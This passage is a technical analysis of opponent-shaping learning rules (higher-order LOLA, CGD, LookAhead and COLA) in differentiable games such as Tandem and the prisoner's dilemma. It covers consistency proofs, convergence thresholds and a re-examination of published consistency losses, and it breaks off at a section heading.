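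### Why a limit is consistent

Willi and colleagues prove (their Proposition 4.3) that iLOLA is consistent if the HOLA steps converge and their slopes, ∇₁h₂ⁿ and ∇₂h₁ⁿ, converge to the slopes of the limit. The proof has four steps.

1. By definition, hⁿ⁺¹ = Ψ(hⁿ).
2. As n grows, the left side tends to the limit h.
3. By the chain rule, player 1's part of the right side is −α[∇₁L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ) + (∇₁h₂ⁿ)ᵀ∇₂L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]. The gradients of L¹ are continuous, so they tend to their values at θ₂ + h₂. The slope ∇₁h₂ⁿ tends to ∇₁h₂ by assumption. The whole expression therefore tends to player 1's part of Ψ(h), and the same argument works for player 2.
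4. Both sides have the same limit, so h = Ψ(h), which is the definition of consistency.

Step 3 would fail without the assumption about slopes, because functions can converge without their slopes converging to the slope of the limit. For example, θ/(1 + n²θ²) tends to 0 at every θ as n grows, so the limit is flat, but the function's slope at θ = 0 is 1 for every n. If an opponent's rules behaved like this, the agents in the sequence would keep responding to a slope of 1, while an agent facing the limiting rule would respond to a slope of 0, so the responses would not converge to that agent's response. This can't happen in Tandem, where the rules are linear. Their slopes are their coefficients, and if the steps converge at every s, the coefficients must too.

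If the recursion converges, it gives a consistent pair. The result doesn't establish when the recursion converges, and a consistent pair can exist even when the recursion does not converge.

### One more derivative at every order

Even where HOLA converges, it is awkward to compute because an agent of order n needs derivatives of the losses of order n + 1. A naive step (order 0) uses first derivatives. LOLA (order 1) differentiates the opponent's naive step, so it needs second derivatives. An order-2 agent differentiates the opponent's LOLA step, which already contains second derivatives, so it needs third derivatives.

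The losses in a differentiable game only have to be twice differentiable. Orders above LOLA need smoother losses, and iLOLA generally needs derivatives of every order. Tandem doesn't show how much computation this can take, because its losses are quadratic and all their third derivatives are zero. The third derivatives aren't all zero in the prisoner's dilemma, and with neural-network policies, higher derivatives soon take a lot of computation. Willi and colleagues avoid computing iLOLA by brute force partly for this reason and partly because HOLA may diverge.

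### Where the recursion breaks down

They show the divergence in Tandem at α = 1, where the order-n step is

hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s)

for both players. At s = 1, the steps of orders 0 to 3 are 0, 4, 12 and 28. Each further order makes the agents push harder, with no limit.

To see what decides between the two outcomes, write the order-n step as (u − 1)s + c. After the other player has taken this step, the sum s becomes us + c, and player 1's loss becomes (us + c)² − 2x. Differentiating with respect to x and multiplying by −α gives the step of the next order:

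−2αu²s + 2α(1 − uc)

Matching this to the same form shows how the two coefficients change from one order to the next:

u becomes 1 − 2αu²

c becomes 2α(1 − uc)

The first formula doesn't involve c, so we can follow u alone. It starts at 1, for an opponent that never moves. It can settle only at one of the two solutions of u = 1 − 2αu², which correspond to the two symmetric linear rules that are consistent in Tandem. Close to a solution, each order multiplies the remaining error in u by about −4αu. At the solution for the well-behaved rule, this factor is 1 − √(1 + 8α). It is negative, so successive orders land on alternate sides of the limit, as the slopes in the table do. The error shrinks as long as the factor is above −1, which means α < 3/8.

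At the runaway rule's solution, the factor is 1 + √(1 + 8α), which is above 2 for every α, so the recursion moves away from that rule unless it hits it exactly. Where HOLA converges in Tandem, it therefore converges to the other rule, under which the riders come to rest.

When α = 1, u goes from 1 to −1 at order 0 and stays at −1, which is exactly the slope of the runaway rule, −2 − 2s. But the constant c doesn't converge, because its distance from −2 doubles with each order. This doubling produces the 2ⁿ⁺² in the formula.

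Convergence slows as α approaches 3/8 from below. At α = 0.1, each extra order removes about two-thirds of the error in u. At α = 0.3, it removes only 16%, so cutting the error to a hundredth of its size takes about 27 further orders. In a game with less convenient losses, those orders would require 27 further derivatives. At exactly 3/8, the recursion still converges, but even more slowly.

Above α = 3/8 the recursion generally doesn't converge. There are coincidental exceptions, such as α ≈ 0.772, where the LOLA step happens to have exactly the right slope and the recursion keeps it, though on a computer rounding errors would soon push it away. Between 3/8 and 5/8 the steps end up alternating between two rules. As α increases above 5/8, they cycle through four rules, then eight, and later there are ranges of α with no regular pattern. The formula for u is a version of the logistic map,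 the standard textbook example of chaos. Beyond α = 1, u grows without bound. The consistency losses that Willi and colleagues measured for HOLA in Tandem fit this pattern, since they fall as the order rises at look-ahead rates up to 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 1.

### A recursion that never settles

At α = 1/2 the numbers are simple enough to follow by hand.

- Order 0 is the naive step, −½(2s − 2) = 1 − s.
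- An order-1 agent expects the other to step 1 − s. The sum after that step is s + 1 − s = 1, whatever player 1 does. Its predicted loss is 1 − 2x, with gradient −2, so it steps forward by 1.
- An order-2 agent expects the other to step forward by 1 regardless. The sum becomes s + 1 and the predicted loss (s + 1)² − 2x, with gradient 2(s + 1) − 2 = 2s. It steps by −s.
- An order-3 agent expects −s. The sum becomes 0, again whatever player 1 does, so the predicted loss is −2x and the agent steps forward by 1.

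Order 3 takes the same step as order 1, so order 4 takes the same step as order 2, and the recursion keeps alternating between 1 and −s. An agent pushes as hard as its step size allows if it thinks its partner will offset any push, and backs off if it thinks its partner will push regardless. Both beliefs are wrong in self-play. Two order-3 riders both advance by 1 at every step, each expecting the other to bring the sum back to zero. Two order-2 riders both step by −s, which turns a sum of s into −s and then back into s.

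At this look-ahead rate, a consistent rule for both players does exist, about 0.618 − 0.382s, but the recursion never gets near it.

Two agents of different orders can still be consistent with each other in this game. Let player 1 be an order-3 agent and player 2 an order-2 agent. Player 1 correctly expects player 2 to step by −s. Player 2 expects player 1 to take the order-1 step of 1, which is also the order-3 step. Both forecasts have the correct value and slope at every s, so f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −s satisfy the consistency equations. The same holds whenever HOLA alternates between two rules in a symmetric game, because each rule is then the LOLA step against the other.

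After one step, the sum stays at 1 and the riders drift as in the earlier example at α = 1. At every step, player 1 advances by 1 and gains, while player 2 retreats by 1 and loses. Which rider gains depends only on which of them reasons to an odd order.

The 3/8 threshold is specific to Tandem. In the Hamiltonian game, where L¹ = xy and L² = −xy, player 1's step is a linear combination of x and y. If the coefficient of x is a at one order, the recursion makes it −2α²(1 + a) two orders later. The error in each coefficient is multiplied by −2α² every two orders, so HOLA converges for α below 1/√2 (about 0.707) and fails to converge at or above that value. The limit is the linear consistent rule that Willi and colleagues found for this game, which exists at every positive α.

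In both games, then, a consistent rule is available at look-ahead rates where the recursion can't reach it.

### A proposed shortcut

*Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) proposed a learning rule, CGD, for finding Nash equilibria in competitive games such as training generative adversarial networks. CGD has a closed formula, which the paper connects to higher-order LOLA, so for a while it seemed possible to skip the recursion.

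At each update, the two players face a simplified local game in which they choose their steps, a for player 1 and b for player 2. Player 1 wants to minimise

aᵀ∇₁L¹ + aᵀ(∇₁₂L¹)b + bᵀ∇₂L¹ + |a|²/(2α)

This is a bilinear approximation of its loss, meaning that it is linear in each player's step and includes a product of the two. The last term penalises long steps. Player 2 minimises the corresponding expression for L². For a given b, player 1's best choice is

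a = −α[∇₁L¹ + (∇₁₂L¹)b]

Player 2's best choice has the same form, and solving the two equations together gives the Nash equilibrium of the local game, which is the CGD update:

(Δθ₁, Δθ₂) = −α(I + αHₒ)⁻¹ξ

As before, ξ contains the two players' own gradients. Hₒ is the off-diagonal part of the game's Hessian, with ∇₁₂L¹ and ∇₂₁L² in its corners and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. For small enough α one can expand the inverse as a series:

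−α[ξ − αHₒξ + α²Hₒ²ξ − …]

Stopping the series after ξ gives naive learning. Stopping one term later gives what Schäfer and Anandkumar call linearized CGD, in which player 1 responds to a naive opponent. With another term, player 1 responds to an opponent who responds to a naive player, and so on up to the equilibrium. Schäfer and Anandkumar conclude that solving for the update through the series "would recover high order LOLA", and later say that linearized CGD "coincides with first order LOLA".

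If this were right, CGD would be the same as iLOLA, and a single formula using at most second derivatives would solve the consistency problem. The third version of the paper still contains both statements. Its acknowledgements thank Alistair Letcher for pointing out an error in an earlier version, but that error was in a convergence theorem. Three years later, Willi and colleagues, including Letcher, showed that both statements are false in general (Proposition 4.4).

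### What the series leaves out

The Nash equilibrium of the local game lacks LOLA's shaping term. Player 1's objective in this game includes bᵀ∇₂L¹, the effect of player 2's step b on player 1's loss. In a Nash equilibrium each player takes the other's step as given, so this term doesn't change with player 1's step a and drops out when player 1 optimises. A LOLA agent treats b as a function of its own parameters, so differentiating the same term gives the shaping term, (∇₁b)ᵀ∇₂L¹.

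Willi and colleagues make the comparison exact with the stop-gradient operator ⊥, which machine learning libraries provide. It leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes its derivative zero. Letcher and colleagues had used it to describe LookAhead. A LookAhead agent takes a gradient step on L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + ⊥s₂), where s₂ is the naive forecast, so the step uses the value of s₂ but ignores its derivative.

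One can build higher orders of LookAhead just as one builds HOLA. Let f₁ⁿ and f₂ⁿ be the steps of order n, starting again from an opponent that doesn't move:

f₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + ⊥f₂ⁿ)] ≈ −α[∇₁L¹ + (∇₁₂L¹)f₂ⁿ]

The approximation is the first-order Taylor one. The corresponding line for Taylor HOLA has one more term inside the brackets, (∇₁h₂ⁿ)ᵀ∇₂L¹. Collecting both players' steps in a vector Fⁿ, the LookAhead recursion reads

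Fⁿ⁺¹ = −αξ − αHₒFⁿ

Starting from zero, this gives F⁰ = −αξ, then F¹ = −α[ξ − αHₒξ], then F² = −α[ξ − αHₒξ + α²Hₒ²ξ]. No order contains a shaping term. Each order adds the next term of the CGD series, so CGD is the limit of higher-order LookAhead, and linearized CGD is LookAhead.

The difference is easy to measure in Tandem by comparing the CGD step with the LOLA step against a partner who follows CGD. Solving the CGD formula gives both players the step −2α(s − 1)/(1 + 2α), which is (1 − s)/6 at α = 0.1. At s = 1, neither player moves.

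1. The partner's step turns the sum s into s + (1 − s)/6 = (5s + 1)/6.
2. Player 1's predicted loss is [(5s + 1)/6]² − 2x.
3. Its gradient with respect to x is (5/3)(5s + 1)/6 − 2, which at s = 1 is 5/3 − 2 = −1/3.
4. Multiplying by −0.1 gives a step of about +0.033.

A consistent rule would give the same answer as this calculation, but CGD gives zero. The 0.033 comes entirely from shaping. Willi and colleagues calculate the gap for any α and s and find that it is zero only where s = −2α. They repeat the check with the Taylor version of LOLA, in case CGD's approximation caused the mismatch, and the equations also fail almost everywhere.

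### Why the claim looked plausible

There is a setting in which one half of it is true. The original LOLA rule of Foerster and colleagues kept the shaping term and dropped the middle term, while LookAhead does the reverse. In the notation used here, the second-order part of player 1's step is

α²(∇₁₂L²)∇₂L¹ for the original LOLA rule

α²(∇₁₂L¹)∇₂L² for LookAhead and linearized CGD

In a zero-sum game L² = −L¹, and both expressions equal −α²(∇₁₂L¹)∇₂L¹, so the two rules are identical, although one comes from influencing the opponent and the other from anticipating it. The paper compares the update rules side by side only for zero-sum games, and the statement about first-order LOLA probably comes from that comparison. The statement is no longer true once LOLA includes the middle term, because LOLA's second-order part is then twice as large.

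The statement about higher orders fails even in this setting. In the Hamiltonian game, suppose every order of LOLA drops the middle term, as the original rule did. Player 1's step is then −α(y + αx) at every order from 1 up. The CGD series gives the same step at order 1 but gives −α(y + αx − α²y) at order 2.

Willi and colleagues say in their survey of related work that CGD addresses the inconsistency in zero-sum games but not in general-sum ones. This slightly overstates what CGD does, because by their own definition it doesn't address the inconsistency in the Hamiltonian game, which is zero-sum. There, CGD gives player 1 the step −α(y + αx)/(1 + α²), while the LOLA step against a CGD partner is −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + α²). The difference is again the shaping term. Within the local approximation, each CGD player correctly forecasts the size of the other's step, in general-sum games as well as zero-sum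 ones, but neither accounts for how the other's step would change in response to its own.

### Recursion without shaping

Removing the shaping term makes the recursion much easier to handle. No agent differentiates a forecast, so second derivatives are enough at every order. The recursion also converges at larger look-ahead rates. In Tandem, a LookAhead agent that expects the other to step f will step −2α(s − 1 + f) itself, so each order multiplies the remaining error by −2α, and the steps converge for α below 1/2 instead of 3/8. In the Hamiltonian game the limit rises from about 0.707 to 1. In both games the matrix formula also gives an answer at higher rates, where the series diverges. (The exception is α = 1/2 in Tandem, where the matrix has no inverse.)

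In Tandem, the LookAhead update at every order is a multiple of 1 − s, so riders on the line s = 1 stay there however high the order. More generally, every term of the CGD series has ξ as a factor, so every term is zero at a fixed point of the game, where ξ = 0.

*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this simplification to deep reinforcement learning. Each agent computes its policy gradient against the other agents' predicted new policies, and the resulting updates become the next round of predictions. An agent's own policy stays at its starting point in every round. The method can estimate all of these gradients from data collected before any agent updated. One variant reweights this data to account for the predicted policies. Others sample new actions for the other agents from those policies and evaluate them with a learned value function. Going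 up a level improves an agent's estimate of the others' policies after their next update, but the agent does not calculate at any level how its own parameters would change that update.

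## How does COLA learn consistent rules, and how close does it come?

COLA (Consistent LOLA) keeps the shaping term but drops the recursion through successive orders of LOLA. Instead, Willi and colleagues train two neural networks until their outputs satisfy the consistency equations.

These networks are update functions with weights φ₁ and φ₂. They compute the changes to θ₁ and θ₂, the parameters of the players' policies.

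### Training a pair of rules

Training starts from a game, a look-ahead rate α and a region of parameter values that the rules should cover.

1. Draw a batch of parameter pairs (θ₁, θ₂) uniformly at random from the region.
2. Feed each pair to both networks, which output the steps f₁ and f₂.
3. For each player, compute the residual, the gap between the two sides of its consistency equation: r₁ = f₁ + α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)] and r₂ = f₂ + α∇₂[L²(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)].
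4. Add the sizes of r₁ and r₂ and average over the batch. This is the consistency loss.
5. Adjust the weights of both networks by a gradient step that lowers the loss, and go back to step 1 until the loss stops falling.
6. Freeze the networks and use them to train the players. From any starting parameters, each player repeatedly takes the step that its network outputs.

The residual r₁ is the amount by which player 1's step differs from the LOLA step against player 2's actual rule. If both players' residuals are zero everywhere, the rules are consistent.

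As an example of a residual, suppose both networks encode naive learning, 2 − 2s, where s = x + y, in the Tandem game with α = 1. Let the batch contain the point x = y = 0.5, so s = 1. Both networks output a step of 0 there, but player 2's step would fall by 2 for every unit player 1 added to x. After player 2's step the sum is 2 − s, so player 1's predicted loss is (2 − s)² − 2x. Its gradient at this point is −4, so the LOLA step is +4 and the residual is 0 − 4 = −4. Player 2's residual is the same, and their squares add 32 to the loss. If both networks encoded the well-behaved consistent rule, 1 − s/2, each would output 0.5. The predicted loss would be (1 + s/2)² − 2x, with gradient −0.5, and both residuals would be zero.

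Each residual depends on both networks, so training can shrink r₁ either by changing player 1's step or by changing player 2's rule so that player 1's existing step becomes the right response to it. COLA uses one program to adjust both rules together, with full access to both losses, so it does not describe two separate agents that each work out a consistent rule alone.

### Why second derivatives are enough

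By the chain rule, the only derivatives in player 1's residual r₁ are first derivatives of the game's loss and ∇₁f₂, the slope of player 2's network. To update the weights, COLA differentiates r₁ again with respect to φ₁ and φ₂. The gradients of L¹ depend on φ₂ because COLA evaluates them at θ₂ + f₂, so differentiating them introduces the second derivatives ∇₁₂L¹ and ∇₂₂L¹, but no third derivatives of the game's loss.

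HOLA needs an extra derivative at every order because it writes the opponent's rule in terms of the game's derivatives. COLA represents this rule with a network, which standard software can differentiate with respect to its inputs however complicated the learned rule is.

### Why descent can reach what the recursion misses

In Tandem, the recursion does not reach a consistent rule when α is above 3/8, even though one exists. COLA can still find one because it searches differently.

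As before, we write a rule that both riders share as (u − 1)s + c and look only at u. Each order of HOLA replaces u by 1 − 2αu². COLA instead minimizes the square of the gap between u and 1 − 2αu². At α = 1 the gap is 2u² + u − 1, which is zero at u = 1/2, the well-behaved rule, and at u = −1, the runaway rule −2 − 2s. HOLA's recursion can't settle at 1/2 because each further order doubles any small error there. Descent on the squared gap still leads to 1/2 from a nearby value, because the squared gap is zero there and positive on either side.

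The same calculation suggests why COLA might avoid the runaway rule. The squared gap peaks at u = −1/4, between the two solutions. A network whose initial outputs are close to zero describes a player who barely moves, so u starts close to 1 and descent takes it to 1/2. This is only a sketch, because a real network has many weights and the two networks need not treat the players alike.

### The settings

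Willi and colleagues used two set-ups, both with the Adam optimiser, a common variant of gradient descent.

The games with polynomial losses are Tandem, the Hamiltonian game and the Balduzzi game. In the Balduzzi game, L¹ = ½x² + 10xy and L² = ½y² − 10xy, so the players interact ten times as strongly as in the Hamiltonian game, and the squared terms pull each player weakly towards zero. For all three games, each network has one hidden layer of eight ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training runs for 120,000 steps on batches of eight pairs, with x and y drawn from between −1 and 1, and the training loss uses squared residuals.

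The other games are the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a single round of matching pennies and two that are new here, the Ultimatum game and Chicken. In the Ultimatum game, player 1 offers a fair or an unfair split of $10, and player 2 decides whether to accept an unfair one. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and if neither swerves, each loses 100. For all four games, each network has three hidden layers of 16 units with the smooth, S-shaped tanh function, and the batches contain 64 pairs. The players' parameters are log-odds (the inputs to the sigmoid), and training samples them between −7 and 7, which covers probabilities from about 0.1% to 99.9%.

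The networks are small. With ordinary bias terms, each polynomial-game network has 33 weights and each prisoner's dilemma network has about 800. The consistent rules for all three polynomial games are linear, and a pair of ReLU units can reproduce a linear function exactly, so these networks can represent the rules exactly. There is no such guarantee for the tanh networks, whose targets are curved functions with no known formula.

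### The measured losses

Willi and colleagues compared COLA with LOLA and HOLA at random points in the training region, using 250 points for the prisoner's dilemma and 1,000 for each of the other games. They trained COLA ten times for each setting. The table shows selected results, with COLA's averaged over its runs. The HOLA column shows order 6 for Tandem and Balduzzi and order 4 for the other games. Lower values mean greater consistency.

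| Game | α | LOLA | HOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 1 | 128 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tandem | 0.1 | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Balduzzi | 0.1 | 300 | 20,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Balduzzi | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Matching pennies | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
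| Ultimatum | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Ultimatum | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 39.6 | 381 | 1.06 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 0.002 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2,429 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| Chicken | 0.1 | 12.0 | 73.3 | 0.70 |
| Chicken | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |

At high look-ahead rates, COLA is far more consistent than HOLA in every game. HOLA's losses grow with its order at these rates, as expected from a recursion that doesn't converge. At low rates, HOLA's losses shrink with its order. COLA still roughly matches or beats HOLA in the polynomial games, where COLA's error is close to the limits of computer arithmetic. In the other four games HOLA is better, often by several orders of magnitude.

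In three of those four games, even LOLA is more consistent than COLA at the lowest rate. In the prisoner's dilemma at α = 0.03, LOLA's loss is 80 times smaller than COLA's. LOLA, HOLA and the well-behaved consistent rules all approach naive learning as α shrinks, so LOLA's error disappears without any training. COLA's error comes from imperfect fitting, and in matching pennies and the Ultimatum game it stays at a few millionths however small α becomes.

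So COLA helps only when α is above a threshold that depends on the game. Judging by the published losses, the threshold is between 1 and 5 in matching pennies, between 0.7 and 1.1 in the Ultimatum game, and between 0.03 and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Willi and colleagues put it between 0.01 and 0.05 in Chicken, where a crash is heavily penalized.

In the polynomial games, the threshold falls as the interaction gets stronger. In the Hamiltonian game, the recursion multiplies the error by −2α² every two orders, so it converges for look-ahead rates α below 1/√2, or about 0.707. The same calculation for the Balduzzi game, where the interaction is ten times as strong, gives a factor of −200α² and a threshold of about 0.071. Willi and colleagues give a value of around 0.02 for the Balduzzi game, but in their measurements HOLA still improves with order at 0.05 and only gets worse at 0.1, which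 fits 0.071 better.

In Chicken at α = 0.01, the CGD rule has a loss of 0.04, more than 40 times LOLA's, which fits the proof that CGD doesn't solve the consistency problem. SOS, a rule that scales down LOLA's shaping term, has a loss of 0.0002, slightly lower than COLA's. At α = 1, CGD and SOS both have losses above 1,000, compared with 0.01 for COLA.

### What the numbers measure

The entries for the polynomial games are plain squared losses, although the captions label them as logarithms. In Tandem at α = 1, a LOLA agent steps by 6 − 2s, while the LOLA step against a LOLA agent is 14 − 2s. Each player's residual is therefore −8 at every point, and the squared loss is 8² + 8² = 128, which matches the published figure. The same calculation for order 6 gives 2 × 256² = 131,072.

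At other look-ahead rates, the squared residuals alone don't reproduce the entries for Tandem. At α = 0.5, for example, the average squared residual of a LOLA pair is 3.33, but the published loss is 12.81. Dividing 3.33 by α² gives 13.3, which matches the published loss within sampling error. The same division accounts for LOLA's losses at the other rates in Tandem and in matching pennies. Apparently Willi and colleagues measured the error in the gradient before multiplying it by α. This affects comparisons between rows of the table but not within a row.

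In Chicken, for example, COLA's loss is 0.70 at α = 0.1 but 0.01 at α = 1, and Willi and colleagues remark that a consistent solution becomes harder to find at 0.05 and 0.1. If the published losses for Chicken were also divided by α², the squared error in the step itself is about 0.007 at 0.1 and 0.01 at 1. These errors are close, so the higher loss at 0.1 may be largely a result of the division.

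Some entries for the Hamiltonian game look like a mistake, because the rows for α = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 almost match the values for Tandem at those rates. At 0.5, the table lists losses of 12.67 for LOLA and 13.00 for order 6, but direct calculation for the Hamiltonian game gives about 0.17 and 0.01. Willi and colleagues used those rows to place the game's threshold between 0.1 and 0.4, well below the 0.707 that follows from the algebra. COLA's entries for the game are around 10⁻¹⁴ at every rate, so the conclusion that COLA finds a consistent rule there doesn't depend on the doubtful rows.

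The consistency losses are easier to interpret when compared with the size of the gradients. In matching pennies, the squared naive gradients of the two players add up to about 0.07 on average over the training region. At α = 10, a LOLA pair's typical error is nearly as large as the gradients, HOLA4's is about ten times as large, and COLA's is about a sixth as large. COLA is therefore much more consistent than the other two, but only approximately consistent here, whereas in Tandem its consistency is nearly perfect.

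If the loss in the prisoner's dilemma is also a sum of squares, a loss of 1.06 at α = 1 means that each player's step is off by a distance of roughly 0.7, or about 0.3 in each of its five parameters. An error of 0.3 in the log-odds turns a 50% chance of cooperating into 57%, and it can recur at every step. Willi and colleagues acknowledge that COLA's losses are high in this game and leave better solutions to future work.

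### Does COLA find the same rules as HOLA?

A low loss shows that two rules are consistent with each other, but not which consistent pair COLA has learned. Willi and colleagues therefore also computed the cosine similarity between COLA's steps and those of LOLA and HOLA. This similarity is 1 if two steps point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

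COLA closely matches fourth-order LOLA at low look-ahead rates, with a similarity of 1.00 in matching pennies at α = 1, 0.97 in the prisoner's dilemma at α = 0.03 and 0.96 in Chicken at α = 0.01. At high rates the rules usually differ more. In the prisoner's dilemma at α = 1, COLA's similarity falls as the order of LOLA increases, from 0.73 with LOLA to 0.63 with second-order LOLA and 0.46 with fourth-order LOLA. In matching pennies at α = 10, it falls from 0.90 to 0.74 over the same orders. In Chicken at α = 1, however, it rises from 0.39 with LOLA to 0.57 with the higher orders.

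Cosine similarity ignores step length, so it can hide large differences. In the Hamiltonian game, the linear consistent step is exactly LOLA's step divided by 1 + 2α². The two steps always point the same way, so their similarity is 1.00 at every look-ahead rate, as Willi and colleagues found, but at α = 0.9 LOLA's step is 2.6 times as long. In Tandem at α = 1, COLA's similarity is 0.94 with both LOLA and sixth-order LOLA. Within the training region, LOLA and sixth-order LOLA each move both riders forward by equal amounts, so their steps have the same direction. But at s = 0, LOLA moves each rider by 6, sixth-order LOLA by 254, and the well-behaved consistent rule by 1.

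In Tandem, we can also use the known solutions to work out which one COLA found. The well-behaved rule would have a similarity with LOLA of 0.95 at α = 0.1 and 0.92 at α = 0.3, which are exactly the values Willi and colleagues report for COLA. At α = 0.5 and α = 1, the same calculation gives 0.96 and 1.00, but the reported averages are 0.88 and 0.94, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.04 across runs. Since COLA's losses are practically zero at those rates too, at least some runs seem to have found other consistent pairs, perhaps from the families in which the two riders follow different rules.

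Willi and colleagues conclude that separate COLA runs tend to find similar solutions, even though the equations allow many. They compared five runs with one another and found average similarities of 0.97 at α = 10 and 0.99 at α = 0.5 in matching pennies, and 1.00 at α = 0.1 and 0.98 at α = 1 in Tandem. They give no such figure for Tandem at α = 0.5, where the runs' similarities with LOLA varied most.

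For the prisoner's dilemma, the evidence that different runs of COLA learn similar rules is indirect. COLA's similarity with HOLA hardly varies between runs, but this doesn't establish that the runs resemble each other. Two steps that each have a similarity of 0.46 with a third can still point in very different directions, with a similarity to each other as low as −0.58. Whether the runs agree matters because rules from different consistent pairs mispredict each other.

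### What limits COLA

COLA learns a rule for one game at one look-ahead rate, so the networks need retraining if the payoffs or α change. For Tandem, training draws 960,000 parameter pairs to learn a rule that can be written in one line of algebra. This much computation is acceptable when the loss has an exact formula, as in all of these games. In a game without one, COLA would have to estimate gradients from sampled play for a huge number of policy pairs that are needed only for training.

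The learned rule is also reliable only inside the region used for training. Outside it, the networks' outputs are extrapolations whose consistency is untested. Two riders at x = y = 0 who follow the well-behaved rule at α = 1 go straight to x = y = 1, which is already the corner of the training region. A low loss inside the region also does not show that the pair can be extended to satisfy the equations everywhere, as the definition requires.

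Covering the region gets harder as the number of parameters grows. Matching pennies has two in total and the prisoner's dilemma has ten. In their baseline runs on the prisoner's dilemma, Willi and colleagues start the players' parameters at random with a standard deviation of 1, so in most runs all ten begin between −2 and 2. A point drawn uniformly from −7 to 7 in ten dimensions has about a four in a million chance of landing in that central part. They don't state how long they trained on this game, but their longest reported run in matching pennies was 80,000 steps. With batches of 64, a run of that length would include only about 19 points from the central part. The networks can generalise from points elsewhere, but we can infer little from the average loss of 1.06 about the error where the players start.

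COLA's loss may stay so far from zero in the prisoner's dilemma because the networks are too small, the training is too short, descent got stuck, or no consistent pair exists. The last explanation is implausible at α = 0.03, where fourth-order LOLA comes within 9 × 10⁻⁸ of consistency, so COLA's loss of 0.16 there must be due mostly to the fitting. At α = 1, HOLA provides no such evidence, and there is no proof that a consistent pair does or doesn't exist.

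Policies with thousands of parameters would make all of this harder. If each player had 10,000 parameters, each update network would need 20,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, and random sampling would almost never produce a pair of policies like those that arise in training. Willi and colleagues list scaling COLA to deep reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks as future work. COLA needs only second derivatives, which removes one obstacle to scaling, but it would still have to learn a rule over a whole space of policies.

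The public *Accompanying repository for COLA* contains a notebook that runs COLA and other learning rules on a set of games and plots the consistency loss. No independent group seems to have published a reproduction of the losses.

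## Does consistency stop agents from leaving stable fixed points?

Willi and colleagues prove that consistent agents can leave stable fixed points (Proposition 4.6), using the Tandem game, where the stable fixed points are all the points with s = x + y = 1. This contradicts the 2018 hypothesis that LOLA agents leave stable fixed points because they mispredict each other, which implies that consistent agents should stay.

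The first of the proposition's two parts is that at α = 1 there is a consistent pair that preserves none of these points. The proof uses the runaway rule, f = −2s − 2, which makes both riders step by −4 when s = 1. The better-behaved rule, f = 1 − s/2, also moves both riders off the line, by +0.5 each.

The second part covers every α and says that no linear consistent pair preserves more than one stable fixed point. The proof is short.

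1. Suppose a linear pair preserved two points on the line s = 1. A linear function that is zero at two points of a line is zero all along it, so the rules must have the form f₁ = a(s − 1) and f₂ = a′(s − 1).
2. After player 2's step, the sum is (1 + a′)s − a′. The LOLA step against this rule is therefore −2α[(1 + a′)((1 + a′)s − a′) − 1].
3. For consistency this has to equal a(s − 1) at every s. Matching the terms in s gives a = −2α(1 + a′)², and matching the constants gives a = −2α(1 + a′ + a′²).
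4. Both can hold only if a′ = 0, which makes a = −2α. But the same argument with the players swapped requires a = 0, which is a contradiction.

Consistent rules can preserve exactly one stable fixed point. At α = 1/2, the rules f₁ = c − x and f₂ = 1 − c − y are consistent and take the riders straight to that point, (c, 1 − c). A related pair does better than the line. At α = 0.4, direct substitution shows that f₁ = 0.4 − 1.25x + 0.25y and its mirror image f₂ = 0.4 + 0.25x − 1.25y are consistent. They bring both riders to rest at x = y = 0.4, where each has a loss of −0.16.

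So the consistency equations alone don't force the riders to push too hard. But these pairs belong to a family whose slopes grow without limit as α shrinks, so they fail the test of approaching naive learning, and HOLA never reaches them. The answer is less encouraging for the rule that passes the test.

### How much does consistency help?

Both LOLA and the better-behaved consistent rule bring the riders to rest somewhere beyond the line, at least when α is small. To find where, set each step to zero. Exact LOLA agents rest at

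s = (1 − 2α + 4α²)/(1 − 2α)²

and consistent agents rest at

s = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2

The riders' summed loss is 2s² − 2s, which is zero everywhere on the line s = 1. For the consistent rule, it is exactly 4α.

| α | LOLA: resting s | LOLA: summed loss | Consistent: resting s | Consistent: summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.021 | 0.043 | 1.020 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
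| 0.3 | 4.75 | 35.6 | 1.42 | 1.2 |
| 1 | diverges | – | 2 | 4 |

Consistency removes only about 6% of the damage at α = 0.01, half at 0.1, and nearly all at 0.3. At α = 1, the agents diverge without consistency but stop with it.

The experiments by Willi and colleagues match the algebra. Trained COLA agents left the stable fixed points and ended up close to where eighth-order LOLA agents did. At α = 1, however, LOLA and eighth-order LOLA both diverged, while COLA converged.

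Consistency therefore reduces arrogance in this game but does not eliminate it. The hypothesis was partly right about the size of the error but wrong that consistency would remove it.

Letcher's thesis contains an earlier hint of this. Letcher tested second-order LOLA in the Humility game, which is similar to Tandem but has losses (x + y)²/2 − 10x and (x + y)²/2 − 10y. At α = 0.05, LOLA agents ended with losses of about 3 each and second-order agents with about 2.4, compared with 0 at the symmetric equilibrium. Full consistency would not have helped, because applying the algebra for Tandem to this game gives a loss of 2.5 each.

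### Why a correct forecast is not enough

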